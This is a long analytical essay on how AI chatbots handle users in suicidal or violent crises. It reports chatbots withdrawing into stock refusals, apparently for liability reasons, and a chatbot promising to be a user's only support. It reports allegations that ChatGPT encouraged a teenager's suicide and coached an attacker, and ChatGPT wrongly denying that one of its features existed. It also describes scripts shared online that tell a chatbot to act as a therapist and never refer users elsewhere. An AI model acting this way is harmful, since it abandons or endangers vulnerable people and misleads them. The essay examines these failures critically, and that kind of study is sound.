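Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some major chatbots withdraw mainly because doing so protects the companies that make them. These chatbots will answer someone who asks how to feel less sad, but they respond to a high-risk question with a refusal or a standard hotline message. A company can expect much more blame for a harmful reply than for an unhelpful one. Withdrawal hurts users, especially those with nobody else to talk to. A teenager who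 describes their distress for the first time and gets a stock reply may not try again with anyone.

Kaveladze and colleagues propose that chatbots act like the gatekeepers in suicide-prevention programmes, who ask directly about risk, stay in the conversation before and during a referral, and look for a next step the person can take. A chatbot might help someone write a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. They also want governments to consider shielding developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines, which makes sense if fear of liability is the problem. They do not want chatbots to replace human help. They say chatbots should tell users that trained people are more reliable, and should recommend emergency care when it is needed, even if the user objects. The proposal covers only adults and older adolescents.

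The argument about motives is based on incentives, not on evidence from inside any company. A referral can protect both the company and the user, and California has required companion chatbots to make one since January 2026. The people who made the proposal also disclose competing interests. Several worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which sells suicide-prevention training.

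Others want firmer limits. Whiteside thinks chatbots should act less like therapists and become more directive as a user's distress rises, repeating each time that they are machines. She describes scripts shared online that tell a chatbot to act as the user's therapist and never refer them to anyone else. A chatbot that mainly tries to please its user might comply. Long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to make mistakes, as Anthropic's tests of Claude showed. Kaveladze and colleagues concede part of this. They say it would be jarring if a chatbot that had spent months playing a zany alien friend suddenly became a crisis helper, but just as bad if it handled the crisis as an alien.

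The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Whiteside's model reply offers to help the user through the next ten minutes and to connect them to a crisis line, with practical advice while they are on the phone, which is much more than giving a number and ending the conversation. The two sides still disagree about how much the chatbot should do for someone who will not seek help anywhere else.

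### How users experience referrals

Users' accounts suggest that many referrals fail. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. About a third of the users had no access to a professional or friend at the time, a third feared being judged, and a quarter did not want to burden anyone. Afterwards, 60% did something that crisis research supports: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep.

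The finding about helplines is weaker than it looks. If one in fifty referred users called, a sample of 53 would contain no callers about a third of the time. With a million referred users a week, that rate would mean 20,000 calls. Only four of the 53 participants described active suicidal thoughts. The survey recruited participants through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, and each described one memorable conversation without supplying a transcript. About four in five were satisfied with the chatbot, so the sample may leave out people the chatbot had failed. The survey also doesn't independently confirm the argument about liability, because all ten of its authors co-wrote the paper that makes that argument.

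The professionals Ajmani and colleagues interviewed valued human contact partly because it takes more effort. The leader of a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder thought this effort made it more worthwhile. She also warned that a chatbot can worsen the disorder by answering endless requests for reassurance, so continuing the conversation is not always the kinder choice.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about examples of refusals, which they rated from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, so both groups were close to neutral, even though most of the examples came from people complaining online. Interviews with six users and ten professionals explain some of the division. One user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, felt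 he was losing a friend when ChatGPT would not continue, but later decided it had been right to send him for help. Another user avoided the American crisis line, 988, because she feared a police visit. The professionals generally supported referral because they thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable for a crisis, but they also thought a refusal might lead a depressed person to conclude that even the AI did not want to help.

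*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger survey that comes closer to the people at greatest risk. It covered 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most were already in therapy or on medication, and their most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody else to watch him if she went into hospital.

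Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible chatbot replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts. Three kept the chatbot engaged, and three offered resources or a handover to a person. The rankings gave a score from −3 to 3, with positive scores favouring resources or a handover. The score averaged 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people at highest risk therefore had, on average, almost no preference between the two kinds of reply. Across all participants, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last.

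Participants approved of chatbots that suggested professional or crisis support, but those who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to contact a professional. Those who received more frequent suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. People with supportive friends may mention them and so prompt the suggestion, so this does not prove that such suggestions work better. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were recalling a year of conversations. The ranking concerned a hypothetical message, and someone in a crisis might choose differently.

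### What chatbots do when the user declines

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). Each conversation began with one of 15 statements written by clinicians, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or the user had declined ten times, the user asked to change the subject and chatted about medieval history.

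Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in persistence, which Nepal and colleagues measured as the number of times a chatbot still recommended outside help after the user had declined. The average ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral after the user's first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended help after the user had declined ten times.

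The table shows six of the chatbots. The three middle columns cover the part of the conversation in which the user was declining help, and give the share of replies that did each thing.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten declines | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way of help | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
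| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 96.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

The chatbots rarely asked why the user was declining help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers. A year earlier, OpenAI had given an example of a similar question, in which ChatGPT asked a user who preferred AI to people what made talking to it feel easier. That example concerned emotional reliance, not suicide. The five OpenAI models in the audit asked about barriers in at most 2.4% of their replies.

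The number of referrals depended much more on the chatbot than on what the user said. After adjustment for differences between chatbots, a statement of intent to die led to 1.26 more referrals than a passive wish to be dead, whereas the most and least persistent chatbots were almost ten referrals apart. Severity had a clearer effect after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of conversations that had opened with a statement of intent and 40% of those that had opened with a passive wish.

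Newer versions persisted less than older ones in all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare them. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. It fell only slightly in the Gemini Flash line, which was near the maximum, and in the two Claude lines, which were already near zero. The data do not show why persistence fell.

The audit has important limits. Its user had no age or history, never gave a full explanation and never changed their mind. Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface without extra instructions, so the companies' own apps may behave differently. A language model coded the replies, and one person checked 100 of them. A referral could be as little as a passing reminder that 988 is always there, so a high score does not necessarily mean heavy pressure. A low score can also mislead, because the script moved on after the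 first reply without a referral. A chatbot that used one reply to respond to what the user had said, and would have suggested help again later, would have counted as dropping the subject.

### Respecting a decision or becoming the only support

On one reading of the audit, a chatbot respects users who decline a referral by dropping it. They have heard the advice, and the law presumes that adults can make such decisions. Repeating a phone number gives them no new reason to call and may annoy them enough to leave. On this reading, Claude Opus 5.5 behaved well. It kept asking whether the user was safe, and in three-quarters of its conversations it mentioned outside help again once the subject had changed.

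On a less favourable reading, the chatbot takes the place of the help it no longer recommends. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the first "no thanks" by promising that it was there and not going anywhere. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 16% of participants used AI as their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. These people have the most to lose if the chatbot gives bad advice or the company withdraws the model.

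The critics have the better argument about the promise, since a company may be unable to keep it, but they haven't shown that more referrals would have helped. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted with referrals the most, yet it rarely asked about safety and almost never offered to keep talking. Its behaviour fits Kaveladze and colleagues' description of a chatbot that avoids the user, although most of the other chatbots stayed in the conversation. A user who has declined a crisis line hasn't declined questions about their safety, so the chatbot can stop repeating the number and keep asking whether they are safe.

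### What gatekeepers are trained to do

Gatekeeper training offers an alternative to both repeating the referral and dropping it. One widely used American programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, teaches the three steps in its name. Nepal and colleagues describe the persuasion as mainly understanding what keeps someone from getting help and solving those problems. Someone who says no because they can't afford a therapist needs different advice from someone who is afraid of hospital.

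The evidence that this training saves lives is thin, however. In 2008 Peter Wyman and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the programme among staff at 32 American schools. Training raised their knowledge and especially their confidence, but on average they did not identify more suicidal students. Identification improved most among staff who already talked to students about distress. Students who had attempted suicide were also less willing than others to talk to adults. In 2015 Danuta Wasserman and colleagues reported a larger trial in 168 schools across ten European countries. Training teachers as gatekeepers did not significantly reduce suicide attempts over the following year, while a programme taught directly to pupils roughly halved them.

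Both trials tested teachers, who see the same pupils every day but may miss signs that a pupil is suicidal or avoid the subject. A chatbot may not share that weakness, because the user has already told it about their suicidal thoughts. But it cannot then walk the user to a counsellor's office or check the next morning that they went. Gatekeeper training is therefore a sensible source of questions for a chatbot to ask, but asking them may not prevent suicides.

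### When persuasion feels like force

Psychiatric research can also help explain when pressure feels coercive. In the 1990s a group funded by the MacArthur Foundation asked newly admitted patients how much choice, control and influence they felt they had had over going into hospital. Legal status was a poor guide to their answers, since some patients who had signed themselves in felt coerced and some whom a court had committed did not. In a 1995 study of 157 patients, Charles Lidz and colleagues found that threats and force were associated with feeling coerced, but persuasion and inducements were not. Patients felt much less coerced if they thought they had been treated fairly, by people who acted out of real concern, were honest with them and listened to their side.

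By this standard, a chatbot can recommend help more than once without making the user feel forced, provided it responds to what they say. Showing the same template ten times fails, however gentle the wording, because it ignores what the user says. The research is correlational, though, and patients who felt coerced for other reasons may have judged everything about their admission more harshly. It also measures only how patients felt. A skilful nurse could make a patient with no real choice feel respected, and a chatbot that writes warmly to millions of people could do the same. A company should therefore not treat users' satisfaction as proof that they were free to refuse help.

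Outside hospital, pressure to accept treatment often involves things a patient cannot do without. In 2005 John Monahan and colleagues published a survey of about 1,000 people receiving public outpatient treatment in five American cities. Between 44% and 59% of them, depending on the city, had experienced at least one form of what the researchers called leverage, in which someone made housing, money, a lighter criminal penalty or avoiding a court order conditional on accepting treatment. Housing was the most common form, and much of the leverage was used without a commitment hearing.

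A chatbot company can withhold conversation from a user, though not housing, and losing the conversation matters more to people who have come to depend on it. Having to call a helpline before the chat continues would be a minor nuisance to someone with three close friends, but a serious threat to someone who confides only in the chatbot. A company that encourages attachment therefore gains leverage over its users, whether or not it means to use it.

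### Changing the model without saying so

A company can also change the help a user receives without asking them. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route some distressed users to a reasoning model, even if they had picked another.

By late September OpenAI was testing the system, and users had noticed. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch between models was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. According to The Decoder, his statement widened the scope from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional topic, and the switch became obvious only to users who asked about it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported complaints from people who were paying for a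 particular model and could not turn the switching off, including one who called it a silent override.

OpenAI then began sending messages from users in distress to a faster model, GPT-5 Instant, when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or automatic selection. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025 say that GPT-5 Instant now handled distress as well as the reasoning model did, and repeat that ChatGPT would tell users which model was in use when asked. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with GPT-4o, the older model that many of the complaints had been about. The notes up to August 2026 don't mention a replacement model for these messages or an end to the routing, so OpenAI's current practice is unclear.

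The closest psychiatric precedent is covert medication, in which staff or relatives hide a drug in food or drink. It has been common in dementia care. In 2000 Adrian Treloar and colleagues reported that 24 of the 34 residential, nursing and hospital units they surveyed in south-east England sometimes did it. English guidance now treats it as a last resort for people who lack the capacity to decide about the medicine. Staff may not do it to a patient who has that capacity and refuses the drug. Before medicating anyone covertly, they should hold a meeting about the person's best interests. They should also record the decision and review it.

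Routing resembles covert medication in its secrecy. Someone else decides that a person needs something different, provides it for their benefit and lets them think nothing has changed. The promise to answer truthfully if asked helps only those who already suspect something. Discovery can also be especially harmful to people with paranoid beliefs. A patient who fears that the nurses are tampering with his food, and then finds a crushed tablet in it, learns that he was right. A user who believes that someone is secretly interfering with her conversations could conclude the same if she discovered the routing.

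But the comparison exaggerates the intrusion. Switching models puts nothing into the user's body, and the user has usually not declined the switch. Companies also often replace and adjust their models, and few people would think each change required consent. This change differs because the system makes it in response to its assessment of the user's state of mind. A better comparison might be a clinic that replaces a patient's therapist halfway through a session because of something the patient said, and has the new therapist continue under the old one's name.

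A short notice that another model was answering would remove most of the deception, but it would also tell the user that something they wrote had been flagged. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed felt ashamed when a chatbot first refused her. She later came to prefer open refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she described as camouflaged, because she could at least tell what was happening. The company could avoid blaming the user by explaining in the notice that it uses a different model for difficult subjects.

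OpenAI's safety summaries of earlier conversations raise a similar problem. In OpenAI's tests, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. When OpenAI announced the summaries, it did not mention any way for users to read or correct them.

### One conversation, three replies

The 34-year-old woman described earlier has thought about suicide since losing her job. She has no plan and does not want her sister to know. She tells a chatbot that the thoughts are worse this week. It gives her the number of a crisis line, and she replies that she would rather not call anyone.

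A chatbot that withdraws might answer, "I'm not able to help with this. Please contact the crisis line above." She already has the number, so the reply gives her nothing new. The chatbot also ends the only conversation in which she has mentioned suicide, without finding out whether she is in danger. If she comes back tomorrow, she will probably talk about something else.

A chatbot that presses might answer, "I'm really worried about you. Please call them now, for me." This sounds kinder, and with some people it might work. But it gives her no reason to think the call would help, and it uses whatever attachment she has to the chatbot. To end the argument, she may say she has called when she hasn't, and the chatbot could not tell.

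A chatbot might answer, "You don't have to call. Are you thinking of acting on these thoughts today? And what puts you off talking to someone?" If she is afraid that a crisis line will send the police, the chatbot can explain when that might happen and admit what it doesn't know. If she can't face speaking aloud, it can suggest a text service. If the difficulty is her sister, it can ask whether she has a friend she trusts and help her write the first message. If she says she simply doesn't want to talk to anyone, it can leave her the number and ask again if things get worse.

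The user's answer about whether she intends to act today matters most. If she says she intends to act tonight, the chatbot should become more direct and tell her why. She can freely give an honest answer only if she knows beforehand whether the company might share it with anyone else.

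## Telling others: trusted contacts, parents and police

Patients in therapy also have to judge who else might hear what they say. Therapists promise confidentiality, but in much of the United States the law can require them to break it if a patient threatens someone else. The rule grew out of a 1969 murder in California.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's health service that he meant to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer abroad. He did not name her, but staff could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him for possible commitment. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go once he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then told staff not to try to detain him again. Poddar stopped coming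 to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

Her parents sued. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists had a duty to warn people whom their patients foreseeably endangered. Psychiatrists objected, the court reheard the case, and in 1976 it replaced the duty to warn with a duty to protect. According to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, the second ruling required a therapist who found that a patient seriously endangered another person to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, putting the patient in hospital or notifying the authorities, so a warning was not always required or always enough.

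Justice William Clark dissented. He expected some people who needed treatment to avoid it once they knew that a therapist might report them, and others to come but hide their violent thoughts. He also thought therapists would commit more patients to protect themselves from lawsuits. He argued that violence would increase as a result. Poddar's case partly supports this, since he left treatment after the psychologist went to the police. But it also suggests that telling only the police may not be enough, because the officers released him and the person in danger never learned of the threat.

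*Tarasoff* concerned danger to other people. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. A California appeal court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. Psychiatrists still had to take reasonable care of suicidal patients, but had no general duty to tell the family. The distinction makes sense because Tarasoff could not protect herself against a threat she knew nothing about, whereas a suicidal patient already knows about the danger, and telling others breaks the patient's confidence for the patient's own good.

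The California ruling applied only in that state, but *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* describes how the idea spread across most of the country, at first through other courts and later mainly through statutes. Twenty-three states had written a mandatory duty into statute by 2012. Others only permitted a warning, and many legislatures limited the duty to threats against an identifiable victim. Clinicians do not always know which rule applies to them. A columnist in *Social Work Today* describes meeting many social workers who wrongly assumed that every state imposes a duty to warn.

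### Did the duty cost lives?

Clark's prediction went untested for decades. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across American states, which had adopted different kinds of law at different times. His model controlled for lasting differences between states, so each state served partly as its own comparison. He found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. Homicide rates are normally counted per 100,000 people, so a state of ten million would have had about 40 more killings a year.

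That is a surprisingly large effect. People in mental health treatment commit only a small share of homicides, so their behaviour would have to change greatly to raise the total by 5%. Edwards had no data on what patients told their therapists or on how many avoided treatment, so he inferred their silence from the rise in homicides. States also did not adopt these laws at random, and many did so in the 1980s and 1990s, when drugs and policing were changing homicide rates at different speeds in different places. His result held up under several alternative specifications, but it comes from a single study. It is a reason to take Clark's fear seriously, but it is not a reliable measure of the damage and does not cover suicide.

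### Which dangers OpenAI reports

OpenAI drew a similar line between danger to others and danger to self. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained that when the company detected users planning to harm others, a small team would review their conversations. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It was "currently" not referring self-harm cases, to respect people's privacy.

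The announcement angered many users. Al-Sibai collected their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Users argued that armed police often make a mental health crisis worse, and that a malicious person could pose as someone else, type threats and have officers sent to the victim's home. Several also predicted that reporting would expand beyond threats to others. *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, from the German outlet heise online, pointed out that OpenAI would need to know a user's location before it could choose which police force to call.

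By April 2026 OpenAI's policy on danger to others was firmer. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) replaced "may refer" with a statement that the company notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. Trained staff first read a flagged conversation in context. They pass a small number of serious cases to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and can draw on mental health experts.

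OpenAI had not announced any change for adults at risk of suicide by then. Its April policy mentions crisis resources and a chosen contact, and reserves police referral for harm to others, but it does not promise never to involve police when a user is at risk of suicide. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, quotes OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data, which permits disclosure to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "to a person". That includes the user, so OpenAI could still disclose data in a suicide emergency.

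OpenAI's position on teenagers changed within weeks of the August announcement. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a suicidal minor whose parents the company could not reach. Altman soon announced this as policy for cases of imminent harm. In November 2025, ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* described the details as still unclear.

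| Danger | Whom OpenAI may tell | What the user has agreed to beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| To another person | The police | The general terms of use |
| To self, adult | A trusted contact, if the user has named one | That contact and the alerts |
| To self, teenager | A linked parent, or possibly the authorities if OpenAI cannot reach a parent | A link between the two accounts |

### A contact the user chooses

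Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is the only one of these arrangements in which the person at risk chooses who will be told. An adult user names one other adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to respond, and the feature stays off until they accept. Either person can withdraw at any time.

When ChatGPT warns a user that OpenAI may alert their trusted contact, it also encourages them to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. If the staff who review the case are also concerned, the contact gets a short email, text or app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so. It doesn't include transcripts or details of the chat. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not always reflect exactly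 what the user is going through.

Leaving out the details protects the user's privacy, but it also makes the message hard to act on. A sister who receives it can't tell whether the user mentioned a passing thought or a plan for tonight. If she lives far away and nobody answers the phone, she may well call the police. So a user who agreed only to a call from her sister could still find officers at the door.

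Trusted Contact helps only people who know about it, and in September 2026 NPR found that many do not. Neither the reporter nor her editor, both ChatGPT users, had ever seen it mentioned. A colleague created a new account and got no prompt about it. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of a different app and acknowledged the feature only after she insisted. OpenAI replied that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

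People in distress may be in no state to set up a trusted contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had been suicidal asked for an option like this that they could arrange while thinking clearly. Psychiatric advance directives, which are written instructions for a later crisis, rest on the same idea. But the people in Whiteside's groups already had human support. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that a chatbot's prompt will persuade people who have never told anyone, since many of them are convinced they are a burden.

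### A parent the teenager did not choose

OpenAI's parental alerts came first, in autumn 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then adjust settings but cannot read conversations. In rare cases, when the software and human reviewers both detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert includes only the information the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then tells the parent. Meta's alerts go further, because its staff notify parents even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

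For most families an alert is probably better than silence, and parents are responsible for a child in a way that a friend is not responsible for an adult. However, neither system checks whether the parent is safe to tell. American child protection agencies find that most people who abuse or neglect children are the children's own parents. An alert could put a teenager in more danger if the distress is about a violent father, or about parents who would throw out a gay son. In August 2025 OpenAI was considering letting teenagers name a trusted contact with parental oversight, but the feature it launched is only for adults. A choice of several pre-approved adults, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would solve part of the problem. Before alerting a parent, reviewers could also check whether the conversation mentions abuse at home and, if it does, contact child protection services instead.

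### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to the police account in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the attacker killed her mother and stepbrother, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself.

OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier over conversations that described gun violence. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities and decided against it. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirming that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack. The company had broken no law, because Canadian law allowed it to share the information in an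 emergency but did not require it to.

OpenAI told the Canadian government, in a letter sent sixteen days after the killings, that it had loosened its test of credible and imminent planning. Under the new criteria, the company can refer a case to the police even if the user never mentions a target, a means or a time. O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds OpenAI's software uses.

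According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the attack. If so, the company had begun to doubt its old test while the closed account was still in its records, and apparently nobody rechecked that account. In March, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Altman agreed to review earlier flagged cases under the new standard. That review may matter as much as the new threshold, because a company that closes an account still has the person's messages even though it can no longer follow what the person does.

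We cannot know whether a report to police in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. Police would have had eight months to visit, ask about guns and speak to the family, but they might have found a teenager who had written violent things, named no victim and committed no obvious crime. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes new press reports in September 2026 which suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. If those reports are right, the decision not to call the police was only one of OpenAI's failures, and a stricter chatbot might have helped without anyone reading the conversation.

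### What governments have asked for since

Canadian ministers first pressed OpenAI directly. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, complained that the company's letter lacked a detailed plan, Global News reported. By April, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, the government's AI Safety Institute had obtained all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report on them. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a single national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police.

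House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a government bill introduced in June, would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a chatbot company should notify the RCMP. The test is reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure "another individual", so it does not cover suicide. A company would have to disclose how many notifications it made and its own criteria for contacting the police, "if any", which suggests that it could have none. The bill would not require companies to search conversations for harmful content.

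The proposed test is much looser than the one Canadian courts apply to professionals. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist examining an accused man for his lawyer learned that the man planned to kill. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the plan, and asked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious harm, and imminence. Bill C-34 mentions neither an identifiable victim nor imminence. The Commission could add both in its guidelines, since it would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

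For suicide, the bill relies on referral. If a user expresses a suicidal thought, the chatbot would have to "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Requiring an available human is an improvement on a list of phone numbers. But the duty covers any suicidal ideation, so a woman who mentions thoughts she has had for months would trigger the same response as someone about to act. A separate clause would make companies follow any further measures the Commission sets by regulation for these situations, so the Commission could later require reports about self-harm without a new vote in Parliament.

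The bill has critics on both sides. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to go further and amend the criminal law to hold AI to account, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article republished by a civil liberties group, objects that the bill makes chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police. It argues that vague duties, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will make companies overcautious. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's review, lists freedom of expression, liberty and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. But most of the public argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. MediaPolicy.ca's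 *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that by early December a parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

American federal law lets companies decide whether to alert the police. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids them to give the government the contents of customers' communications, but makes an exception if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Van Dort, writing for a Minnesota law journal, proposes requiring companies to send serious threats to a central tip line, modelled on the one that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Independent experts would decide which reports to pass to the police. This would take the hardest judgement away from companies worried about blame. But an image of abuse is usually illegal in itself, whereas a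 violent message may be a threat, a story or a bad joke, so the experts would need far more context, which they would get by reading more private conversations.

California's law on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, requires companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis service but not to tell anyone else about them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Suicide is not a crime in EU countries, so this duty does not cover users who endanger only themselves. It is also unsettled whether every chatbot counts as a hosting service. The laws and proposals therefore mostly preserve the distinction that American courts drew in the 1970s. Meta's plan to contact emergency services about suicidal users of its chatbot goes beyond what any of them requires.

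### How one disaster moves a threshold

The *Tarasoff* and Tumbler Ridge cases each began with a killing that someone might have prevented by telling the right person. In *Tarasoff*, the California court's final ruling came almost seven years after the murder. The judges heard objections from psychiatrists, changed the form of the duty and published a dissent that predicted its drawbacks. State legislatures then spent decades adjusting the duty, often by narrowing it. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI took just over two weeks to tell Canada about its looser criteria for reporting users. The company consulted experts, but it published neither their advice nor any estimate of how many more users it would report.

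Many legislatures responded to *Tarasoff* by requiring an identifiable victim, which spares therapists from reporting every violent fantasy. OpenAI moved the other way and dropped the need for a named target. Requiring one could miss a person who writes about attacking a school without naming anyone. But a test that requires no specific target, means or time depends almost entirely on the reviewer's impression of how dangerous the user is, and such impressions kept Johnnie Baxstrom and hundreds of others locked up in New York.

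A single disaster is also a misleading guide to the choice. People outside OpenAI know about the one account it should have reported, but they can't see how many similar accounts belonged to novelists, angry teenagers or people who frightened themselves and calmed down. Psychiatrists learned how often they had been wrong only because a court made New York move the Baxstrom patients. Bill C-34 would require companies to count their reports to the police, but not to find out how many of the people they reported were dangerous.

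### Two deaths and the case for telling someone

The case for alerting others to suicide risk rests largely on people who told a chatbot what they told nobody else. Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege in their lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, helped him draft a farewell note and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Even on the company's account, the system repeatedly detected the danger, but his parents, who were best placed to act on it, did not know.

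Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died in February 2025. Months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop with a ChatGPT persona she had used as a therapist. Her human therapist had not known she was suicidal, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. In a 2025 essay, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote that Sophie had told her parents she was suicidal the December before she died, but had hurried to reassure them. An alert might have shown them how serious the risk was.

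These deaths are strong evidence that referral alone can fail, but weaker evidence that an alert would have worked. Sophie Rottenberg was an adult, so she would have had to name a contact in advance. Her mother, Reiley, raised a harder problem. She wrote that a human therapist might have had Sophie committed, and that perhaps Sophie hid her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared this. If so, she confided in ChatGPT partly because it would not tell anyone. If it had had a duty to report, she might not have confided in it, and the 1,800 pages might not exist.

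### What people stop saying

There seems to be no study of whether chatbot users hide suicidal thoughts once they learn that a company might report them. OpenAI could compare what users disclose before and after each announcement, but it has not published such a comparison. The closest evidence comes from therapy, medicine and schools.

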